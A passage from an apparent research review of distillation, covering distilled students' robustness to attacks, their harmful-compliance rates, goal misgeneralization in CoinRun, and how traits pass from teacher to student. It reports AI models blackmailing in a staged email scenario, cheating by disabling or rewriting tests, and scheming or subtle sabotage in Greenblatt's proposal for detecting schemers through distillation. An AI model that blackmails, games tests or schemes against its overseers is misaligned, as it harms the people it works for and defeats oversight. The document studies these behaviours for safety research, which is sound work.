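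The student keeps choosing the same action as long as the gap stays positive, so a wide gap and a gentle slope both help. The first part of the loss discards the teacher's preferences among the other actions, although Rusu and colleagues' KL loss had worked well because it kept them.

Qu and colleagues tested A2PD on five Atari games. Under attack, the teachers' scores fell to almost zero on Freeway and Road Runner and to the minimum of −21 on Pong. The students' scores hardly changed. On Pong, a student averaged the maximum of 21 under one attack, and on Bank Heist, another scored 1,621 under attack and 1,617 without. Without an attack, the students scored about the same as their teachers on three games and lower on Boxing and Road Runner.

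These students were trained with both parts of the special loss and had a different network design from their teachers. The lowest weight the researchers tried for the sensitivity term was 0.001, not zero. The comparison therefore shows the effect of A2PD as a whole, without separating out how much ordinary distillation contributes. The attacks in the main results also use the network's gradients to find harmful changes, and A2PD is designed to make some of those gradients small. A student may resist such an attack because it is robust, or because the gradients are too small to guide the attack.

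Earlier work on image classifiers is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, in which teacher and student both train at a high softmax temperature and the student then runs at a temperature of 1. The attacks they tried mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner soon showed that attacks adapted to the defence succeeded about as well as on undistilled networks.

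The temperature explains why the defence looked so strong. Suppose a student trained at temperature 100 assigns 95% probability to the right class and 5% to a single alternative. The network's raw scores for the two classes must then differ by 100 · log(95/5), or about 294. At temperature 1, the alternative's probability falls to about 10⁻¹²⁸, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the loss is then zero too, so an attack that follows it fails, even though a small change to the image could still alter the answer. Testing the robustness of a distilled model, including a language model, therefore requires attacks designed for that model.

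### New and altered problems

Most tests of reasoning models on altered problems compare them with other kinds of models, not with their teachers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several. In one, changing only the numbers in mathematics problems clearly lowered reasoning models' accuracy. In another, reasoning models were more robust than non-reasoning models to junk code and misleading comments in programming tasks, but some alterations still caused many errors.

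*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models generally coped with changes of wording but did much worse when the text was distorted or encoded visually, and models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families dropped to 0% on some tasks. These results don't show that distillation makes models fragile, because the models differ in size and pretraining as well as in how they learned to reason. Claude 4.6 Opus, a leading proprietary model, also lost 52%.

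*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) makes a better-controlled comparison, though it uses new problems rather than altered ones. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-32B. One learned from 920 R1 traces, and the other three trained by reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 examples.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
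| None | 16.8% | 8.3% | 49% |
| Distilled from R1 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 50.6% | 32.9% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | 41.9% | 33.3% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 27.3% | 10.2% | 37% |

The distilled model kept the largest share of its score on the newer test, narrowly ahead of ORZ. Some of the reinforcement-learned models also seemed more prone to overfitting, according to the paper. But the distilled model had a much larger and stronger teacher, so its advantage may come from better problem-solving methods rather than a more robust way of learning them.

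None of these results comes from a controlled comparison between a student and its teacher on altered problems, so they don't show whether R1's students are more or less sensitive than R1 to a change of wording.

### Harmful requests

There is more evidence on whether distilled models refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues had found that training on mathematics traces made models much more willing to comply. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared training on reasoning traces with reinforcement learning, using three models built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained one by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The other two, OpenThinker and s1.1 (a successor to s1), had learned from reasoning traces. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier.

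| Prompts | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | OpenThinker | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 varied harmful requests | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| 178 requests for hate speech | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| 100 on physical safety | 16% | 14% | 35% | 29% |
| 100 other harmful questions | 10% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| 40 on controversial topics | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 30% |

Both distilled models gave more harmful answers overall than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks maintains safety, but on the largest set of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose by almost six points, more than chance would explain. The average across all their models is favourable largely because two of them started from a mathematics model with very weak safeguards and improved.

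Their theory explains why reinforcement learning might do less harm. It assumes a penalty β for moving away from the starting model. For any prompt, the best policy then gives each possible line of response r a probability proportional to

(starting probability of r) · exp(success rate of r / β).

If every response to a harmful request earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and the probabilities don't change. Ordinary fine-tuning on traces has no comparable term keeping the model close to its starting point. In practice, training can still change how a model handles harmful requests, because the same weights produce its answers to those and to mathematics problems. The reinforcement-learned model may also have done better because its training changed it less. It was trained with early stopping, and the distilled models learned from different data.

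Results for R1's own students are less consistent. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared all six with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. One test used multiple-choice questions about risky content, and another used requests that a model should refuse.

| R1's student | Risks identified: instruction-tuned | Risks identified: student | Harmful answers: instruction-tuned | Harmful answers: student |
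|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Compared with their instruction-tuned counterparts, four of the six students were worse at recognizing risky content, and all six were worse on questions about discrimination. Yet four gave fewer harmful answers than those counterparts, and the other two gave very few. Zhang and colleagues treat the instruction-tuned models as the students' state before distillation. This is wrong for at least the 32-billion-parameter student, because DeepSeek started from the plain pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, which had no safety training for distillation to remove.

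*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference on another test. Instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers to 20% of harmful prompts, while distilled models did so for 80%. But the distilled models disclosed private information less often, and their answers to neutral prompts were only slightly more toxic.

Kini and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of fine-tuning on traces, reinforcement learning and distillation, but these categories overlap. Their fine-tuned models included s1.1, which is a distilled model, and one of their reinforcement-learned models, DeepScaleR, started as R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student. The comparison therefore can't show which kind of training caused a change in safety.

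If the students refuse less often than R1 does, it doesn't follow that refusals are hard to copy, because the students' data predates R1's last round of reinforcement learning. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), that round used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, and DeepSeek documents no such safety training for the students. R1 is also a weak standard for robustness. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 attempts to get harmful answers from R1 succeeded.

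A student can also learn unsafe habits from traces whose final answers are acceptable. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined why models fine-tuned for safety on distilled traces still gave harmful responses. The main cause was passages in the traces where the teacher wavered over whether to fulfil the request. Such passages are not harmful in themselves, so safety classifiers often fail to filter them out.

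Developers can improve safety after distillation. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used a single data set to train R1's 7-billion-parameter student for safety. The student scored 0.76 and 0.59 on two safety tests after fine-tuning, compared with 0.78 and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), training the same student on safety examples from Qwen3-8B improved its safety by 25.3% but made its reasoning noticeably worse. Models trained on safety examples they had written themselves kept their reasoning ability.

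## Which goals the student takes over from its teacher

A student that copies its teacher's behaviour could take over either a habit or a goal. An agent with a habit acts the same way in certain situations regardless of the outcome, while an agent with a goal changes its actions when the way to reach some outcome changes. Both can produce the same behaviour for a long time, so researchers can tell which one the student has taken over only in situations where the two would lead to different actions.

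### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example of a mistaken goal comes from CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, the only reward in the game, and reaching it ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

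To distinguish this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. In one, an agent pursues some reward function R. In the other, a device follows a fixed rule d without pursuing anything. With prior probabilities η for each reward function and rule,

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy earns little reward in the new situation even though p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun comes from watching the agents.

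A goal of reaching the end wall would explain most of the agents' behaviour as well as a goal of going right does. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the wall passable. Agents reached it 114 times and kept going every time, but their value estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The same agent had therefore learned two different mistakes. A student that copied its action probabilities would learn to go right, while one that copied its value estimates would learn to rate the wall highly.

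Game scores are a poor guide to which goal an agent has learned, because many coins lie along its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline that only ran and jumped to the right at random got the coin 55.5% of the time. Langosco and colleagues measured a similar base rate with an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real coin less often than that. The agents may therefore have responded to the coin to some extent. However, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

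A little variety in training largely fixed the problem in the coin game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Another Procgen game, set in a maze, needed more variety. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

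In a third game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Some spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys shown in their inventory at the top of the screen.

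### Why copied moves leave the goal open

Suppose an engineer records a CoinRun teacher on its training levels and trains a student on the recordings. Let π_coin be a policy that heads for the coin and π_right one that heads for the right-hand end. Both choose the same actions in every recorded situation, so

L(π_coin) = L(π_right),

and the distillation loss gives the student no reason to prefer one to the other. More play on the same levels doesn't help. Neither do the random moves that Rusu and colleagues used to vary their recordings, because touching the coin ends the level and the recordings never show an agent with the coin behind it. Which policy the student learns depends on its design and starting weights. It may well find "go right" easier, as its teacher apparently did, but it could also acquire the intended goal from a teacher that lacked it.

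Varied levels helped in reinforcement learning because an agent that ran past a coin lost reward, but a student has no reward to correct it. If the engineer records the misguided teacher on levels with randomly placed coins, the recordings show it running past them, and the student learns to do the same. The extra variety would then specify the wrong goal more precisely. Weltevrede and colleagues' bound on test scores doesn't contradict this, since it assumes a teacher that plays perfectly on the training levels.

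No published experiment seems to have distilled a CoinRun agent of this kind and then moved the coin. The Procgen students of Lyle and colleagues played only the ordinary versions of their games. With few resources, one could train several students from different random weights on the teacher's ordinary play, place coins at random, and compare how often the students, the teacher and the invisible-coin baseline miss them. If the students disagreed with one another, that would confirm that the recorded moves did not determine which goal they learned.

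### What written reasoning could add

A reasoning trace can distinguish goals that actions can't. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the CoinRun teacher wrote a short trace on each level, and that a trace mentioning the coin is three times as likely from a coin-seeking teacher as from one that just runs right. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before · Π [ P(traceᵢ | coin) / P(traceᵢ | right) ].

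If a reader starts with even odds and sees five independent traces that all mention the coin, the odds become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, in favour of the coin. If the traces say only "jump over the gap", which either teacher would write equally often, each trace has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay even however many the reader sees.

A trace that doesn't mention the coin can also be evidence about the teacher's goal. Suppose a coin-seeking teacher mentions the coin in 60% of its traces and a right-running teacher in 20%. A trace that mentions the coin is then three times as likely under the coin-seeking teacher as under the right-running one, and a trace that doesn't is half as likely (0.4/0.8). Three traces with the coin and two without therefore favor the coin-seeking teacher by 27 · ¼, or about 7 to 1.

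The calculation assumes that the traces are independent, but five copies of one stock phrase provide little more evidence than one. It also assumes that the traces reflect what drives the teacher's choices, which the evidence on faithfulness gives reason to doubt. The odds also describe what an ideal reader could infer, which may differ from what a student learns. A student trained to predict tokens might learn to write "get the coin" on every level as a habit and still run to the right, because the phrase and the movement always appeared together in its training data.

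### Gemini 3 Flash with different teachers

Researchers have run experiments on language models that change only the teacher. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) provides one reason to run them. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual supervised data, without the later training stages. On tests of alignment, refusals and cheating in programming tasks, the resulting models behaved much like the finished ones. Most such traits in Gemini therefore seem to come from pretraining and imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The team doesn't claim that this holds for other model families.

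In a second study, Google DeepMind looked for the source of three unwelcome traits that Gemini models showed after supervised fine-tuning:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarizes documents from that year.
- Blackmail: in a staged scenario, the model works as an agent with access to a company's email and threatens to reveal an affair it has read about.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

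The team trained the student, the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash, four times on the same 10,000 prompts, with a different set of answers each time. The prompts were chosen at random from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of the three to the same degree. One set of answers came from Olmo's own training data and was written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

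Date confusion and blackmail in students depended on the teacher. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers and largely disappeared with the Olmo data. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score high or low where their teachers did. However, students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion fell when the Olmo prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, and with the Olmo prompts, it hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

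Ability alone doesn't explain the difference in blackmail. Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity, which may be why it didn't use it. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data noticed it only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to act on it.

Next, the team looked for the answers responsible for date confusion and blackmail. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date, and 540 had one in which a model role-played. The table shows how treating the date prompts differently from the rest affected date confusion, and how treating the role-play prompts differently affected blackmail.

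| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's data | Yes |
| Olmo's data | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect.

Date confusion also depended on a narrower set of data than blackmail did. Only the date prompts changed date confusion by more than their number would predict, while almost every group of prompts the team tried affected blackmail. Blackmail rose even when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, all from a safety data set. When the team mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random, date confusion grew smoothly with Gemini's share, but a smaller share was enough to produce blackmail.

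### The same method across model families

Google DeepMind's main teacher and student were both Gemini models, but they differed in size and starting weights. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the approach with open models from unrelated families, using 20,000 prompts of the same kind.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in essentially every run of the scenario. The first student, the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, didn't pick up the behaviour, blackmailing in at most 1% of runs. The second, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, is much larger and had already been through chat training. Conmy then either deleted the 844 role-play prompts from Nemotron's training data or had another Qwen model, which blackmails 2% of the time, answer them instead of Gemma.

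| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The rate after training on all of Gemma's answers varied between 21% and 31% over three runs, so the gap between deletion and replacement is far larger than the variation between runs. It is less clear why one student took over the behaviour and the other didn't. Conmy considered whether Qwen lacked the ability to use tools and reason through the scenario, but both students engaged with the scenario and both were unreliable with tools. A small Llama model didn't take over the behaviour either, but it often wrote gibberish in this scenario.

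Conmy's experiment on political censorship is the clearest example of how a student can take over a teacher's behavior from data with little visible connection to it. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about on topics such as Tiananmen. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% before training. Conmy used a classifier to remove every training example that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, only 4 of the 20,000, and the trained student still denied about 35%. Adding 660 questions about China raised the rate to 48% when the answers came from Qwen, but lowered it to about 5% when they came from the more honest Gemma 3. Follow-up work suggests that broader political content may cause part of the effect, in which case a wider filter would remove more of it.

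The Qwen student also picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3, although in Google DeepMind's study students' negative emotion had barely depended on the teacher. The student's outbursts were much milder than Gemma's. Filtering with several passes of an automatic judge removed twice as many examples as one pass, but lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10. Both scores were well above the score of a control student trained on Llama's answers.

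### Why deletion fails

Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filtering works so badly. One is subliminal learning, but that effect is usually weak between models with different starting weights, and these traits passed between such models. Three other explanations deserve more attention.

The filter may miss mild examples, such as answers with a trace of irritation that no judge would flag, and thousands of these might add up. Conmy's results with a stricter filter are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because 93% of the additional examples it removed had scored at most 2 out of 10, and removing them hardly helped. Still fainter signs could matter, though, and a developer couldn't count on spotting them by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to build 6,575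 small data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. On a sample of 64 sets, machine-learning researchers picked out the side effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. The search favoured surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

A second explanation is that during fine-tuning the student infers what sort of assistant would write these answers, then fills in the rest of that persona. This would explain how a few hundred role-play answers can affect behaviour in a blackmail scenario. But the student can't be adopting one complete Gemini character, since the three traits responded differently to the same changes. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the teacher's name either. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the Qwen student no longer identified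 as Gemma but expressed just as much distress.

The training data may also leave the behaviour unspecified, so that the student relies on what it learned in pretraining. This explanation fits the negative emotion in Google DeepMind's study, which changed with the prompts but not with the teacher. It can't fully explain the blackmail, because the same prompts with another teacher's answers gave a different result.

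The last two explanations work best together. Deleting examples leaves a gap that the student fills from the general pattern of the remaining answers, most of which still come from the old teacher. Replacing the examples instead gives the student a target that contradicts this pattern. The 2% of CoinRun levels with misplaced coins worked in a similar way because they supplied cases where the intended and unintended lessons conflicted, which removing ordinary levels would not have done.

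It is unclear whether any of these students inherited a goal. Date confusion is a mistaken belief or a habit of doubting, not a goal. Blackmail looks more like goal-directed behaviour, but Google DeepMind calls the scenario "highly contrived" and suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles. A student that copies this tendency may blackmail because the story seems to call for it. In Conmy's runs, blackmail appeared almost only when the prompt gave the agent the goal of serving American interests and events at the company conflicted with that goal. The prompt therefore supplied the goal, and distillation made the student more likely to use blackmail to pursue it. Stronger evidence of an inherited goal would be a student that pursued the same goal without being told to and found other ways to reach it when blackmail was impossible.

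### Correct answers from teachers with opposite priorities

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) came closer to testing a goal, because its teachers differed in how they weighed two outcomes. Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when this served its task, and another to avoid the harm even when this made it do the task less well. The training used only 22 scenarios. Both teachers then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and only correct answers were kept as training data for the students. Students with different base models, one of them an older Qwen model, learned from these answers and then took ManagerBench, a test in which an agent must choose between its objective and human safety.

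A few words could have caused most of the effect. To test this, Tang and Yen had both teachers predict each next token, and marked the tokens that only the teacher that wrote the text predicted correctly. These divergence tokens made up about 2% of the text. The table shows how often students avoided harm when they were trained without the divergence tokens, or without the same number of randomly chosen other tokens.

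| Student | Tokens left out | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 31.0% | 58.1% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 27.5% | 53.6% | 26.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |

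Training on correct answers to ordinary questions was thus enough to shift the students' choices by more than 20 points. The divergence tokens, often everyday words such as "how" and "rather", accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect, but not all of it. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the difference. After further training on human preferences about safety, both Qwen students avoided harm more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's student avoided it in 39% of cases, compared with 52% for the unaltered teacher's student. With Mistral models as teachers, the effect was weaker, and in one student it was almost absent.

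The shift looks like a change of priorities, but part of it may be a response to wording. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant in control scenarios where only property was at risk, so they had not simply learned to care more about people. In another test, agents under pressure could switch to a harmful tool that the researchers gave either an alarming or a harmless name. When the name was alarming, the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the tool more often than its counterpart did, but results were less consistent when the name was harmless. The tool's description stated the same consequences under both names, so an agent that acted on consequences alone would have ignored the name.

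The effect also appeared in on-policy distillation, where the students never read text written by the teacher. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 7 to 9 points less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding one. But on-policy training can keep some habits from transferring. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) used a teacher instructed to speak only Spanish. Its students picked up Spanish in most setups, but not when they wrote their own text and trained on the reverse KL divergence, because a student that almost never writes Spanish gives the teacher no Spanish tokens to reward. This barrier doesn't apply to a priority that shows in the choice between two common English words, since the student already uses both.

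Agents that use tools can also inherit habits of action. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), a student that had learned software repair from Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted its teacher's entire set of actions. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed ones 19.3%, so the resemblance is a poor indicator of whether it was solving the problem. The teacher's visible actions don't always explain what a student inherits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students acquired an unsafe preference from cleaned-up recordings in which the teacher's visible choices were, if anything, more cautious than those of an ordinary model.

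### Acceptable answers and unwanted reasoning

A trace can carry a tendency that its final answer doesn't show. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) demonstrated this with programming problems, each with one incorrect test. A model could write a correct program and fail that test, or cheat by adding a special case to pass it. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests at any cost, and it cheated in 28% of its attempts. They sampled up to ten attempts per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked them by hand. They then trained the same model on these solutions and their traces, without the instruction.

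After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had learned from was honest. Cheating fell when the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts.

Filtering by outcome explains part of this. Write h for the instruction, z for the trace and y for the solution. The training data follow

q_kept(z, y | x) ∝ q(z, y | x, h) · [1 if y is honest, otherwise 0],

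and the student learns to produce them from x alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the teacher's traces under the instruction express the aim of passing every test, and that 60% of these still end in an honest solution. Of the remaining traces, 90% do. The overall rate of cheating is then 28%, as in the experiment, and the share of surviving traces with the unwanted aim is

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36) = 50%.

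The filter lowers the share of traces that express that aim only from 60% to 50%. If the model would express it in 10% of its traces without the instruction, training on the filtered data still teaches the model to express it much more often. In the actual data, 50% of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong.

These traces also affected other models, which is evidence against a purely subliminal effect. GPT-4o cheated more after training on them. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had often cheated before training, cheated less, but still more than when trained on the same examples with the instruction left in. Whether a trace full of tests raises or lowers cheating seems to depend on how much the student already focuses on tests.

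The experiment used only 146 examples, and the researchers didn't train a student on the solutions without the traces, which would have shown directly how much the reasoning contributed. They also don't believe this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat. Still, the experiment helps distinguish a learned habit from a learned goal. None of the student's examples showed cheating succeed, so it can't have learned that cheating works. It more likely learned to think about the tests while it worked, and these thoughts sometimes led to cheating once no filter removed the solutions that cheated.

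Ordinary filters are also less reliable than this one. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to a number puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed an automatic test. o4-mini had cheated in 1.2% of the solutions they kept, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Students trained on this data almost never cheated at first. But after reinforcement learning with the same automatic test as the reward, one student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, cheated in 96% of its answers. Most models that went through reinforcement learning without first training on this data never learned to cheat.

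The form of the cheating suggests that the Qwen model inherited the habit from o4-mini and that the reward later strengthened it. The model nearly always disabled the test, as in o4-mini's examples, whereas a smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number. Some of the trained models also cheated on unrelated programming problems. A Llama model of similar size did not start cheating, despite being given the same examples. Tests right after distillation would have shown hardly any difference between the students.

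## Whether imitating a goal-seeking teacher produces a goal-seeking student

A student can match a goal-seeking teacher on every recorded trajectory without seeking a goal itself. It may have habits that lead to the teacher's goal in familiar situations. It may instead predict, by inferring what sort of agent produced the text so far and writing what that agent would write next. Or it may choose actions for their effects, as the teacher does.

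Blocking the usual route to the goal exposes a habit but not a predictor, because an accurate prediction of a resourceful agent is also resourceful. Write h for the text so far, i for a possible agent and πᵢ for that agent's policy. A predictor's probability for action a is

p(a | h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) · πᵢ(a | h),

whereas a student that acts for effects picks the action with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | a, h) · U(o),

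where o is an outcome and U(o) is how much the student values it. If P(i | h) falls almost entirely on one competent agent with the same values, the two rules give nearly the same actions.

A student that predicts its teacher's actions differs from one that pursues a goal when the evidence about the author changes but the consequences of each action don't. Suppose a student is repairing a program, and an engineer inserts into its history some clumsy edits that were later undone. A predictor now has reason to expect a beginner, so its next edits should get worse, while a student that acts to make the program work has no reason to edit badly. It is also a sign of prediction or habit if the student repeats a teacher's characteristic mistake even though it can explain, when asked, why the step is wrong.

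Neither test is conclusive. A student that chooses actions for their effects might imitate a beginner because it takes that to be the task, and a predictor trained heavily on one character could ignore the clumsy edits.

### A student that samples from many agents

Ryan Greenblatt's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025) bases a safety proposal on this distinction. A developer suspects a powerful model of scheming, which means behaving well while covertly working towards other aims. The developer trains a weaker model, one that is clearly not scheming, to imitate the powerful one. In the central case, the student is the base model from which reinforcement learning produced the teacher. This distillation takes very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning, so the developer can try it repeatedly with different data.

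Greenblatt's main hope is that the developer can choose that data. Reinforcement learning has to use the tasks that improve the model most, even if the model cheats on many of them. Once a capable model exists, it can demonstrate the same abilities on tasks where it doesn't cheat, and the developer can filter out the remaining bad examples. But filtering may not be enough, since deleting the examples that seemed responsible for blackmail in the experiments did not remove the behaviour.

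A more speculative hope is that the student becomes a predictor. Many agents with different aims would have produced the same recorded trajectories. Reinforcement learning may have made the teacher one of these agents, but the student might assign probability to several of them and act as a different one each time it runs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the teacher is a skilled schemer that never misbehaves where anyone could notice. No number of test runs would reveal its scheming. If the student acts as a clumsier schemer and misbehaves noticeably in 10% of runs, the chance of catching at least one attempt in 30 independent runs is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

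Greenblatt sees two further advantages. A coherent schemer might control its own internal activations, but one that the student merely predicts could not. The teacher might also limit the effect of corrective training by changing its behaviour only in the situations being trained. A predicted schemer may have no such control, so training the student to imitate people or a weaker, trusted model could displace it altogether. During distillation, the developer could put one prefix on the suspect model's trajectories and another on the trusted model's, then use the trusted prefix afterwards.

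The proposal depends on the student remaining uncertain about which agent it is imitating, but trajectories contain a lot of information about their author. If a rival agent's predictions differ from the teacher's by a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, 10,000 tokens of the teacher's text typically shift the odds in the teacher's favour by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. R1's students learned from 4.3 billion tokens. This evidence would not rule out agents that differ from the teacher only in situations outside the data, but the teacher's style on ordinary tasks may reveal what it does in those situations. Greenblatt accepts that the student might end up predicting even the teacher's rare failures with high confidence.

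Another of his doubts, which doesn't depend on prediction, is that gradient descent may find roughly the same internal structure in the student as in the teacher, because that structure best explains the trajectories. The student would then have the teacher's safety problems even if no recorded action was bad. And if training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, better data won't help. He rates techniques of this kind as "mildly to moderately promising" and finds their effectiveness hard to judge.

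One of his related ideas would be useful even if the student ends up scheming. If the teacher's trajectories contain sabotage too subtle for people to notice, the student must come to understand it well enough to copy it. There may be a period when the student understands the sabotage but wouldn't yet lie about it. Developers could put the suspicious examples late in training and, as the student learns them, question it in a format very different from the trajectories.

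Researchers could test the sampling idea by giving a teacher a hidden strategy, distilling its ordinary work into its base model, and running the student many times in situations where the teacher would use that strategy. Greenblatt's hope would be supported if the student's strategies varied across runs, and his doubts would be confirmed if it used the teacher's strategy every time.

### Game students with nothing to predict

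An Atari student that starts from random weights has never encountered other agents, so it has none to choose among. If its recordings came from two players, one passing obstacles on the left and the other on the right, it would learn to make each move half the time. Because it sees only the last few frames, it can't use earlier play to infer which player to imitate, and might switch between them from one obstacle to the next. A network with a longer memory could imitate one player consistently. The Decision Transformer comes closer to a predictor, since it takes a desired score and the play so far as input and can imitate weak or strong play to match, but it learns about those players from the game recordings themselves.

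The nearest counterpart to Greenblatt's distribution is a group of students trained on the same recordings but starting from different random weights. Each student is one sample, fixed when training ends. Weltevrede and colleagues averaged such students in ensembles to get better scores, but an engineer could instead look for situations where the students disagree.

It is also unclear how far the frozen game teacher itself chooses actions for their effects. A DQN chooses moves by their estimated reward, but a frozen one would keep collecting the same objects if the designer changed which ones earn points. It adapts to a new reward only when further training changes its weights, and recordings made after training has ended don't show that adaptation.

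### Imitating a learner with frozen weights

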